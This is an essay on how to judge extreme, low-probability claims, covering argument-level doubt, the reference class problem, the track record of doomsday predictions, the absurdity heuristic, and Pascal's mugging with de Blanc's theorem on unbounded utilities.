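In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander, a writer on rationality, distinguishes between two probabilities. The internal probability is the one an argument gives for its conclusion. The external probability is the one a person should hold after allowing that the argument may be wrong. Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. The chance that a programmer introduced a bug or a staff member mixed up the candidates' names is far higher than one in a billion, so nobody should be that confident of the result.

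Doubt about an argument raises a tiny probability and lowers one near 1. One might object that a bug could have made the incumbent's chances look worse than they are, so doubt shouldn't lower them. Alexander replies that a flawed model leaves a person with whatever probability she had before she saw it. If that was 50% and the model has a 1% chance of being worthless, her probability is 0.99 × 0.999999999 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 99.5%. Ord and colleagues reply similarly that when P(X|A) is extremely small, practically any value of P(X|not A) will be higher.

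A lottery ticket is an exception. Suppose Bob has one of a billion tickets, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has rigged the draw. Nobody has more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for any other player, so his chance of winning is one in a billion either way:

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹

In the lottery case, P(X|not A) equals P(X|A), so doubt about the argument A doesn't change the probability of X. That probability is tiny because the possibilities are divided into a billion equal cells, and even a rigged draw would have to pick one of them. The same applies to the chance that the next meteorite will hit a particular square metre. But nobody has divided the collider's possible outcomes into a billion equal cells of which only one is a disaster.

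Even in the lottery example, the effect of doubt depends on what kind of flaw is possible. Alexander mentions an organiser who declares every player a winner and splits the prize. If the chance of that is 1 in 100 million, Bob's chance of winning something is about 11 in a billion, and most of it comes from the possibility that the organiser does this.

Alexander uses the collider to show that doubt about an argument limits how far it can lower a probability. Some people online had used cosmic rays to put the chance of disaster as low as 1 in 10²⁵. But someone only 99% sure of that argument could use it to lower her earlier probability by a factor of about 100 at most. If she had started at one in a million, she should have ended at about one in 100 million. The difference between fast and slow black holes was the kind of flaw she should have allowed for.

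### Doubt about which group a claim belongs to

People often estimate a small probability from the record of a group instead of calculating it. Choosing the group is a separate problem, but even after choosing one, they may be unsure whether the claim belongs to it. The same formula covers this doubt if A now means "the claim belongs to the group".

Suppose a group's claims are true one time in a million. A new claim is 95% likely to belong to the group, and if it doesn't belong, it is 10% likely to be true:

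0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.005

The claim has a probability of about 0.5%, or 1 in 200, which is 5,000 times the group's rate. Almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim doesn't belong to the group, multiplied by the 10% probability that the claim is true if it doesn't. The table shows how the result depends on both numbers.

| Probability of being true if outside the group | 95% likely to belong | 99.9% likely to belong |
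|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| One in a million | One in a million | One in a million |

So the 10% needs its own argument. Suppose a stranger writes that a distant relative has left you a fortune, and you think the letter is 95% likely to be a fraud. If it isn't, it probably comes from a firm that traces heirs, and 10% is easy to defend even though the firm may have the wrong person. Now suppose a stranger says he can double a gold bar by magic, and you are again 95% sure that he is a fraud. If he isn't, he is probably joking or deluded, and the gold will not double in either case. Your doubt about the classification is the same in both examples, but it justifies the extra probability only for the inheritance.

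We can also check the result against records. If letters like this one have a 0.5% chance of being genuine, about 50 in every 10,000 should be genuine. If nobody can find one among 10,000, either the 5% or the 10% is much too high.

A reader can also count the same doubt twice. If the group is "letters from strangers promising money", the letter certainly belongs to it, and the group's record already includes the genuine ones. Doubt about membership matters only when the group is defined by something the reader can't see directly, such as an intention to deceive.

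### Many small probabilities together

Dismissing each claim in a group does not justify dismissing the possibility that at least one is true. If 1,000 independent claims each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability that all of them are false is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905. The chance that at least one is true is therefore about 9.5%.

This can change what is worth doing. Suppose each claim describes a different disaster that would cost 5,000, and investigating one claim costs 1. The expected loss from each disaster is 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5, so no single claim is worth investigating. But the expected loss from all the disasters together is 500, so a general precaution that protects against them all, such as a food reserve, would be worth buying for 100.

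The 9.5% depends on the claims being independent. The chance that at least one is true is only 0.01% if they all rest on one assumption and are true or false together, and 10% if no two can be true together. The calculation also depends on how people count claims. If someone rewrites one prediction in ten slightly different ways, the ten versions have to share the original probability, because rewording a prediction doesn't make the disaster more probable.

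Sandberg argues that even very improbable dangers can matter when the possible harm is global, but that the set of barely possible dangers is so large and vague that we have no rational way to tell which ones are safe to ignore. Sandberg's partial answer is to give more credence to coherent scenarios, especially those that fit theories physicists have not ruled out. This standard justified investigating the risk of a black hole at the collider, but not the risk of killer tomatoes.

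### Would the method forbid dropping a pencil?

Allowing for a possible flaw in every argument seems to rule out every action if the stakes are high enough. Nobody can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) finds a hint of the same complaint in NASA's response to the engineers who warned against launching Challenger: "When do you want us to launch – never?"

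Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses balance. This is a good reply because a decision depends on the difference in risk between the two options, not on the total risk of either. Running the collider was different, since some serious physical theories implied that it could make black holes. Johnson applies the same distinction to a physicist's joke that the collider had a minuscule chance of producing dragons. No one had identified a process that could produce dragons, whereas the critics were worried about a specific process that their opponents' own theories allowed.

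The balance can still be hard to judge when both options could be dangerous. Johnson quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who called the collider "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". If that were even slightly plausible, cancelling the experiment would carry a risk too.

Ord and colleagues admit that their method also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept experts' figures as they stand. The probability in their example is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is only ten times lower than the one in a million their method gives.

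That is a fair defence, but it shows how easily people can abuse the formula. When someone averages several estimates, the largest usually dominates the result unless it gets very little weight. So anyone who wants a claim to look important can propose a high probability for it and ask others to grant that this figure has some chance of being right.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar charge against some defenders of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. Their case often relies on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is implausible at the outset and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. Some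 defenders respond that even a small probability, such as 1%, is enough because the future could be so valuable. Thorstad calls this response a gambit because these defenders assume that critics can't rule the hypothesis out, then assign it a substantial probability without new evidence.

Thorstad objects that anybody can invent more claims of this kind. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Nobody can rule it out with certainty, but Thorstad would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most of the countless detailed stories about the future can't be true together, so most must have tiny probabilities. The membership calculation has the same limit, because if 1,000 incompatible claims each received 0.5%, their probabilities would add up to 5, which is more than the maximum of 1.

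Another objection is that each use of the gambit lowers the expected value further. If a conclusion needs six doubtful assumptions and each gets a probability of 1% given the others, the expected value falls by a factor of a trillion. Thorstad allows that the expected value might still be large enough for longtermists after one use of the gambit, but probably not after a dozen.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for a particular probability. In an earlier paper, Thorstad had doubted the importance of preventing extinction because the hypothesis was "probably false". Chappell objects that this doesn't follow, since a 1% chance of enormous stakes can still dominate the calculation. He also thinks the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols.

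Chappell is right that showing a claim is probably false, or that the evidence for it is inconclusive, does not show that its probability is negligible. But this doesn't justify his figure of 1%, which was only meant to persuade people who already shared something like his priors. Thorstad divides the strong version of the hypothesis into four parts: the risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and it will stay low for about a million years. For the whole hypothesis to have a probability of 1%, each part must have a probability of roughly 1 in 3, given the parts before it. If each of those probabilities is only 1 in 100, the probability of the whole hypothesis is 1 in 100 million.

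## Which group of claims should an extreme claim be judged with?

We can doubt whether a claim belongs to a group only after somebody has chosen the group. The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that anything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of groups. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which we want to know how likely a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis is to die. We could use the death rate among men of forty or the death rate among people with tuberculosis, and these may be very different. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem.

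Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This works for a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis if we have records of enough such men. It fails if the man belongs to two overlapping classes and nobody has statistics for the overlap. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. The crowd included 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he paid is 1% if we judge him as a member of the crowd, 90% as a Scout and 67% as a Canadian.

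Like Reichenbach, many philosophers have held that we can't infer anything in such a case. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that we can often still draw an informative conclusion, and the rodeo is a good example. Nine of the ten people who paid were Scouts, so only one was not. Two Canadians paid, so at least one of them was a Scout. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout, so he paid. We can work this out only because somebody counted everyone at the rodeo, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

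The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide action, not only those that define probability as a frequency. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional. The probability that a man dies given that he is forty then doesn't conflict with the probability that he dies given that he has tuberculosis, because they are answers to different questions. But Hájek conceded that anyone making a decision still needs to know which probability to use.

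### The outside view

Despite this problem, forecasting from a class often works very well. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. A forecast based on the details of the case takes what they call the inside view, and one based on the record of similar cases takes the outside view.

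*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces their example. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team on a high school curriculum about judgement and decision making. The team members' estimates of how long a complete draft would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same stage. The expert said about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

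According to *The outside view*, the expert's first estimate was much like everyone else's, even though he already knew about the other teams. Even the handful of cases he recalled from memory gave a better prediction than the judgement of people who knew the project in detail. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman treats a category's record as a baseline prediction, which can then be adjusted for what is special about the case.

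Yudkowsky describes similar results in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. Picturing the details of a task made people more optimistic. Yudkowsky accepts the outside view here because each new essay is like another ball drawn from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. He doubts that forecasting the far future is like drawing from such a barrel.

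### Choosing the class to suit the conclusion

Yudkowsky's post came out of a dispute about whether AI might one day improve itself rapidly and transform the world. A forum user called taw put this idea in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world" and said that class had a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson instead compared it with earlier jumps in the rate of growth, at the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from these that the next jump could bring an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would contain the origin of life and the origin of human design, which would suggest an even more drastic change.

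Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side has a class that supports what it already believed. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their examples. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he had told Hanson that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from a single distribution, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such requirement for the data.

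Hanson later replied to the complaint about tennis by saying that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. An outside view relies on surface features already known to be useful, while an inside view relies on more theoretical ideas and longer chains of inference. People who disagree about which category to use can therefore compare how clear each one is and how well it has worked in the past. This test is helpful, and taw's category does badly on it, because its success rate is zero only if we leave out everyone who expected industry to create a new world.

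Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions. But a causal argument about something unprecedented has no track record, and a long one can go wrong at many steps. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several reference classes and suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Using several classes makes it harder to win an argument by choosing one convenient class, though someone still has to decide which classes to include and how much weight to give each.

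### Matching many records at once

People who make thousands of similar predictions can do better than choosing a single class. Roth and Tolbert describe a hospital that predicts which patients will return within 12 weeks of leaving. They call a set of predictions consistent with a class if the average prediction for its members is close to the share who return. The predictions are multicalibrated if they are consistent with every class on a list, even when the classes overlap.

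Suppose the hospital sorts its patients by age and by whether they live alone, which gives four groups of equal size. It starts by predicting 20% for everyone.

| Patients | First prediction | Corrected for age | Corrected for living alone | Share who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70, living alone | 20% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Over 70, living with others | 20% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Younger, living alone | 20% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
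| Younger, living with others | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The first prediction is right for the hospital as a whole, but 30% of patients over 70 return and only 10% of younger patients do. After the hospital corrects for age, its average prediction for people who live alone is still 20%, but 25% of them return. So it adds 5 percentage points to their predictions and subtracts 5 from the others. The corrections lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15 and then to 0.1475. The score can't fall below zero, so the hospital will eventually run out of large errors to correct, however many classes it checks.

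A rival forecaster could instead predict 40%, 20%, 10% and 10% for the four groups, and her averages would also be right for the over-70s, younger patients, people living alone and people living with others. To settle the disagreement, the hospital makes a new class of the patients for whom her prediction is higher than its own, those in the first and last rows. Her average prediction for this class is 25% and the hospital's is 20%. Since 20% of these patients return, she has to change her predictions.

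Roth and Tolbert show that, with enough data, two forecasters can always correct their predictions until they nearly agree on nearly every case. If they disagree substantially about many cases, their disagreement identifies a class on which at least one of them is wrong. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate.

The method needs a lot of data. Roth and Tolbert say it needs roughly 34,000 cases for two fairly good forecasters to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The cases must be independent draws from the population the forecasters want to predict, and no class can be very rare. Roth and Tolbert also say the method cannot settle a disagreement about one individual, like Alfred.

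Nobody has data of this kind for extreme claims. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, probabilities of 4% and one in a million would count as agreeing. Reducing the tolerance to 1 point, with the rest of their formula unchanged, would take about 280 times as many cases, or more than nine million. There are at most a few hundred well-known predictions of the end of the world, and a claim about a new technology may come from a population that did not exist when people made the earlier predictions. Still, someone who dismisses a claim because it belongs to one class can check whether her probability also makes sense for the claim's other classes.

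### "Doomsday predictions have always failed"

According to Daily Friend's *How climate alarmists fuel climate denial* (2021), an opinion column, Wikipedia listed 190 forecasts of the apocalypse and 53 predictions of the second coming of Christ, 48 of them for dates that had passed. *Memetic Judo #1* sets out the argument people draw from such lists, that new predictions of human extinction are dubious because earlier ones have never been correct. The post accepts this as a legitimate but weak inductive argument.

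The argument is stronger if it is based on how people make these predictions. Preachers have calculated dates from scripture and astrologers have read them in the stars, and their methods have failed every time. Frightening stories also spread well whether or not they are true. If a new prediction came about in the same way, we have good reason to ignore it. Counting the failures adds little. After 48 failures, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next date a probability of 1 in 50, which almost everyone would find absurdly high. We reject the next date because we know how the preacher arrived at it, and that reason doesn't apply to a warning reached in another way.

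The record also depends on what we mean by doomsday. The table separates three kinds of warning that people often count together.

| Warning of | A failure | A success | What distorts the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Every dated prediction whose date has passed | None | Nobody could record a success |
| Mass death | Vast famines forecast for the 1970s | Warnings of a pandemic in the years before COVID-19 | Prevention can make a true warning look false |
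| Harm from a new technology | Railway travel causing insanity | Textile machines putting workers out of work | People choose the examples and disagree about what counts as harm |

Mass death has happened many times, as in the Black Death and the Second World War, so a forecast of it is not extreme in the way that a forecast of extinction is. But we can't count every such disaster as a successful prediction. Nobody in the Americas had predicted the smallpox epidemics that killed enormous numbers of people there after Europeans arrived. To work out how reliable warnings of mass death are, we would need to count the warnings as well as the disasters.

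Will Petillo, who wrote part of *Memetic Judo #1*, looks only at threats that many relevant experts took seriously. Petillo counts the fear that population would outrun food as false, and the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have at least partly averted. By this count, most of the expert warnings on the list were about real dangers. But Petillo admits to working from memory, and a sceptic could add another false alarm, the warning from early twentieth-century biologists that humanity was degenerating genetically. It is also doubtful that the hole in the ozone layer threatened human existence. The list is a fair reason to separate expert warnings from religious ones, but it is too short to give a success rate.

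### Coffee, trains and crying wolf

A single example of a groundless fear is very weak evidence that a new fear is groundless. Sceptics sometimes point out that rulers once feared coffee houses and coffee turned out to be harmless, and suggest that the latest fear will come to nothing too. But everybody already knew that some fears had been groundless, and the speaker went looking for one. An opponent could just as easily mention tobacco or leaded petrol, which did great harm before people worried enough about them. People who defend extreme claims can make the same mistake. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but this doesn't show that any other supposedly impossible technology is possible.

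A list of failed fears is stronger evidence than a single example, if somebody can show that groundless fears are more common than neglected dangers. Defenders of the old doomsayers say that even the usual examples are less clear-cut. Rulers feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and writing did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. On this view, the doomsayers often predicted the change correctly, but later generations minded it less or gained more from it.

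Critics answer that these cases are also hand-picked. For every warning that came true, they can name one that didn't, such as the fear that the game Dungeons & Dragons would turn children to Satanism. Sceptics usually claim that people are biased towards expecting catastrophe, not that no technology has ever done harm, and only an unselected sample of warnings could test for that bias. The examples also concern social change, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone can predict mass death. I think the critics are right on both points, but the same objections apply to the sceptics' own lists.

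One version of the "crying wolf" accusation is that people have greeted every new technology as the end of the world. This exaggerates what they feared. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers were alarmed when overhead electric wires killed people in the street, but neither group was predicting extinction. *Memetic Judo #1* adds an argument from the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy that the largest possible accident grows as technology becomes more powerful. A sword can do more damage than a club, and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities. If so, our survival of earlier technologies is weaker evidence that we will survive more powerful ones, though this doesn't show that any particular invention is dangerous.

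Predictions about the year 2000 show how hard it can be to judge whether a warning was right. Many computers stored years as two digits, and some people expected power cuts and crashing planes when 1999 became 2000. Very little went wrong. Programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the warning may have been both true and useful. Sceptics point out that countries that did much less also had few problems. But those countries may have depended less on computers, or used software that American companies had already fixed.

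The second version is that people worried about AI have already made predictions that failed. Their defenders reply that critics seldom cite a specific, dated prediction, and that asking for regulation as a precaution is different from forecasting a disaster without it. Both replies are fair, but a warning with no date can't miss its date, so the fact that it hasn't failed is little evidence that it is right. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also complain that there is no standard argument for AI catastrophe that they could answer. A warning is easier to judge if it specifies something we should see before the disaster.

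### Nobody survives to record a success

Rode and Fischbeck note in *Apocalypse now?* (2021) that people observe apocalyptic forecasts "only in their failure". If a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. A record of past extinction forecasts would therefore contain no successes, whether such forecasts were worthless or fairly reliable.

Suppose 48 independent extinction forecasts have passed their dates. If each had a 10% chance of coming true, the probability that all of them would fail is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. If the forecasts were about ordinary events, 48 failures would therefore be strong evidence that the chance was much lower than 10%. But with extinction forecasts, anyone alive to count them is certain to find that all 48 failed, whatever the chance was. On this reasoning, the failures are no evidence about the chance.

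Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a large firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, yet it seems reasonable for him to conclude that they meant to miss. In the same way, humanity's survival may be evidence that the dangers were small. The dispute matters less if we can find evidence that would be visible to survivors whether the dangers were large or small.

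Smaller disasters are one source of evidence. A danger with a good chance of killing everyone would usually have some chance of killing only a third of humanity, and the survivors would have left records. Historians don't find a string of such disasters on the dates that prophets chose. Fossils are another source, because they let us count the extinctions of other species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk from natural causes of around 1 in 10,000 per century. Comparing humans with typical mammals raises another reference class problem, since we live on every continent and can store food.

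Tegmark and Bostrom also try to avoid the selection effect in their limit on natural catastrophes of one in 10 million per century. They use the date when the Earth formed, because living observers could have found an earlier or later date for their planet, and most would find an earlier one if catastrophes that destroy planets were common. Kent's objection leaves the limit in doubt for most of the dangers they discuss. Neither this limit nor the fossil record covers dangers that people create.

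Uneven attention has also filtered the list of forecasts. Rode and Fischbeck studied forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. A reader who remembers the most prominent forecasts will therefore tend to remember the more confident ones, and may judge careful warnings by how those turned out.

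### What a poor record leaves standing

Even an unfiltered record full of false alarms would not make a warning worthless. Suppose 1% of new technologies are seriously dangerous. People give a warning about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a technology is dangerous after a warning is:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.009 ÷ 0.306 ≈ 2.9%

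Of 10,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those attract a warning. Another 2,970 warnings concern harmless technologies. So about 97% of all warnings are false alarms, yet a warning raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 3%. Without a warning, the probability falls to about 0.14%, roughly a twentieth of what it is with one.

We can't judge how informative warnings are from the share that were false alarms. We need the ratio between the share of harmful technologies that people warned about (90%) and the share of harmless ones (30%). To estimate the second share, we would have to count the harmless technologies that nobody worried about, which lists of failed fears leave out. If people had also warned about 90% of harmless technologies, a warning would be no evidence of harm.

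Prevention makes the record of warnings look even worse. If people act on 60 of the 90 true warnings and avert the harm, a historian who counts only actual disasters will find that 30 of 3,060 warnings came true. That is about 1%, the same as the rate of danger among all technologies, so the warnings will seem uninformative even though a technology that drew one was about three times as likely to be dangerous as the average technology.

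The source of a warning can matter more than its subject. Suppose specialists warn about 60% of dangerous technologies but only 2% of harmless ones. Their warning raises the probability that a technology is dangerous from 1% to about 23%. Grouping specialists' warnings with those of street preachers obscures how informative the specialists' warnings are. But a very small prior is still very small after it is multiplied by three, as when one in a million becomes three in a million. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the stakes and the downsides of acting.

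### "That's absurd"

Many people dismiss extreme claims because they sound ridiculous, without thinking of any record. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky suggests that they are judging how far a claim departs from what they regard as typical. This is often sensible, since most objects don't fall upwards. Yudkowsky thinks it fails when we know a deeper law that overrides the appearance, as with a helium balloon, or when the world's surface features are changing quickly. In 1913, for example, the radio inventor Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for saying that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic, which engineers did two years later.

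Yudkowsky concludes that over the past few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by calling things absurd. A reader of the post objected that Yudkowsky was looking only at absurd-sounding things that happened and forgetting the absurd predictions that failed.

We can work out what Yudkowsky's conclusion would require. Suppose "absurd" means a probability of 1% and "I don't know" means 50%. On the logarithmic score, calling predictions absurd does better as long as fewer than about 15% of them come true. If one in ten comes true, someone who calls them all absurd is overconfident by a factor of ten but still scores better than someone who says "I don't know". The reader is probably right, since it would be surprising if 15% of all the strange predictions people made in 1900 had come true. This argument supports treating strange claims as unlikely,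 but not giving them extremely small probabilities, because anyone who takes "absurd" to mean one in a million scores worse than someone who says "I don't know" if even 6% of the claims come true.

Claims that conflict with well-tested laws should be judged separately from predictions that merely sound like science fiction, which break no such law. Yudkowsky notes that none of the strange events of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, though another reader replied that nuclear reactions would have broken it as physicists stated it in the 1850s. We should dismiss an inventor with a perpetual motion machine because of that law, and the long list of failed machines only confirms it.

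### When a good argument should not persuade

A person might also distrust her own ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, which Scott Alexander calls "epistemic learned helplessness". He describes being convinced by books of fringe history, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. He realised that in this field his feeling of being convinced had little to do with the truth, so he went back to what most historians believe.

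This is a sound use of Bayes' rule. If clever advocates would convince someone 80% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong, her being convinced is no evidence that they are right. She should keep her prior, even if she cannot find the flaw in the argument. Doing so also protects people from frauds and cults, who often have more practice at arguing than their victims do. For someone with no training in physics and little time to check, it is probably the best way to treat a stranger's proof that the world is about to end.

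But both 80% figures depend on the person and the subject. If wrong advocates convinced her only 40% of the time, being convinced should double her odds. Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. It doesn't excuse specialists from checking the steps when they can, and an outsider can still ask whether independent specialists have checked them.

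The policy of ignoring the arguments is also less neutral than it looks when the subject is new. In ancient history, someone who follows it can fall back on a consensus that experts have tested for generations. If specialists disagree about a new danger, she has no such consensus and has to take her prior from a reference class. "Doomsday predictions have always failed" is itself an argument for choosing a particular class, and it is short, familiar and easy to find convincing.

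## Why does Pascal's mugging arise, and can different probabilities stop it?

*Pascal's Mugging*, which Yudkowsky wrote in October 2007, describes a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens that otherwise he will use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. Almost everyone would conclude that he is lying, because his story requires our world to be a computer simulation that he can control from outside. But a person who maximises expected value has to multiply the probability that he is telling the truth by the number of lives, and he can make that number as large as he likes. He can therefore accept that she will almost certainly disbelieve him and still argue that she should pay. This makes him harder to ignore than a stranger who offers a proof that the world is about to end, which she can ignore if she distrusts her own judgement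 of arguments.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) rewrites the case as a dialogue and replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for extra days of happy life. Pascal values each happy day equally, without any upper limit, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one such day to him. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), and the probability that the mugger both has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). At that probability, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth as much to Pascal as his wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

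Bostrom's mugger succeeds because Pascal states a probability before he hears the reward. Yudkowsky was worried that a reasoner who follows a standard rule for setting priors could be mugged without being tricked into naming a number. In a 2013 follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*, he argued that Bostrom's reward of 10¹⁸ days was far too small to show the problem, since he would assign a probability below 10⁻¹⁸ to a stranger's claim to such powers.

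### Pascal's wager with finite stakes

The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because God might exist and the reward would be infinite. Any probability above zero, however small, gives an infinite expected value when multiplied by an infinite reward. But this also weakens the wager, because the same reasoning applies to other gods we can imagine, such as one who rewards only the followers of another religion or, in Yudkowsky's example, a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. Every option then has an infinite expected value, and it is easy to argue that the infinities cancel.

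That reply does not work against the mugger, because his offer is finite and two finite amounts cancel only if they are equal. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal says he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

The contrast depends on treating all infinities as the same size. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses infinite numbers of different sizes, so a chance p of heaven is worth p times as much as heaven. On that approach, if one of two rival gods was slightly more probable, their rewards would not cancel either.

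### Why huge numbers are cheap to describe

Yudkowsky was worried about Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the preference for simple explanations. It measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it, and halves the prior probability for each extra bit. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million. The numbers in a hypothesis can grow much faster than the length of its description, so this penalty is less strict than it looks.

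Yudkowsky uses a notation in which each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. The number in the mugger's original threat, 3↑↑↑↑3, has four arrows. A very short program could calculate any of these numbers if it had enough time and memory, and only a program's length affects its prior probability in Solomonoff induction.

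Suppose the mugger's whole story, including the number of lives, takes 1,000 bits to describe. Its prior is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹.

| Lives at stake | Expected number of lives |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻²⁸³ |
| A googol (10¹⁰⁰) | 10⁻²⁰¹ |
| A googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros) | 1 followed by a googol minus 301 zeros |

A penalty for complexity easily offsets the first two offers. A story of more than about 332 bits is improbable enough to outweigh a googol lives. To outweigh a googolplex, the story would need more than a googol bits, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Yudkowsky concludes that the problem begins with numbers that need at least two rounds of exponentiation.

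He also considered a prior that penalises hypotheses for the computing time and memory they need. This would stop the mugging, but it would favour the hypothesis that distant galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computing than real galaxies.

The reasoner's expected values stop existing, which is a worse problem than losing five dollars. When she predicts an observation, each hypothesis contributes its probability multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so the sum over all hypotheses approaches a fixed value. Utilities, which measure how good outcomes are for her, have no such upper limit. Suppose hypothesis n has probability 1/2ⁿ and payoff 2ⁿ. Every hypothesis then contributes 1, and the total grows forever. This is the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle about a bet on coin tosses whose prize doubles with each toss. If the payoffs are 4ⁿ and alternate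 between gains and losses, the contributions are 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, and the running total goes 2, −2, 6, −10 and so on without approaching any value.

The problem arises even without a mugger. A person deciding whether to close a window would have to consider very unlikely hypotheses in which closing it saves 3↑↑↑3 people, and others in which it kills them.

### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that this failure is general. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that chooses an input to an unknown function and cares about the output. The agent has already seen the outputs for a finite number of inputs. The expected utility of any untried input is undefined if three conditions hold:

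- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen.
- Some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities.
- The agent's utilities are unbounded, and some program can calculate a lower limit on their size that is also unbounded.

The proof uses numbers that grow faster than any program can follow.

1. For each n, take the largest output that any of the first n programs produces for the untried input. No program can calculate this sequence of records, and it overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
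2. For each record, construct a hypothesis that matches everything the agent has seen and then produces an output whose utility is at least as large as the record.
3. By the second condition, some computable function limits how improbable these hypotheses can be. The records overtake that function infinitely often.
4. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility at least as large as one divided by their probability. Each contributes at least 1 to the sum, or at most −1, so the sum cannot settle.

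Step 2 also explains why more data would not help. However much the agent observes, some computable functions will fit the data so far and produce something enormous next.

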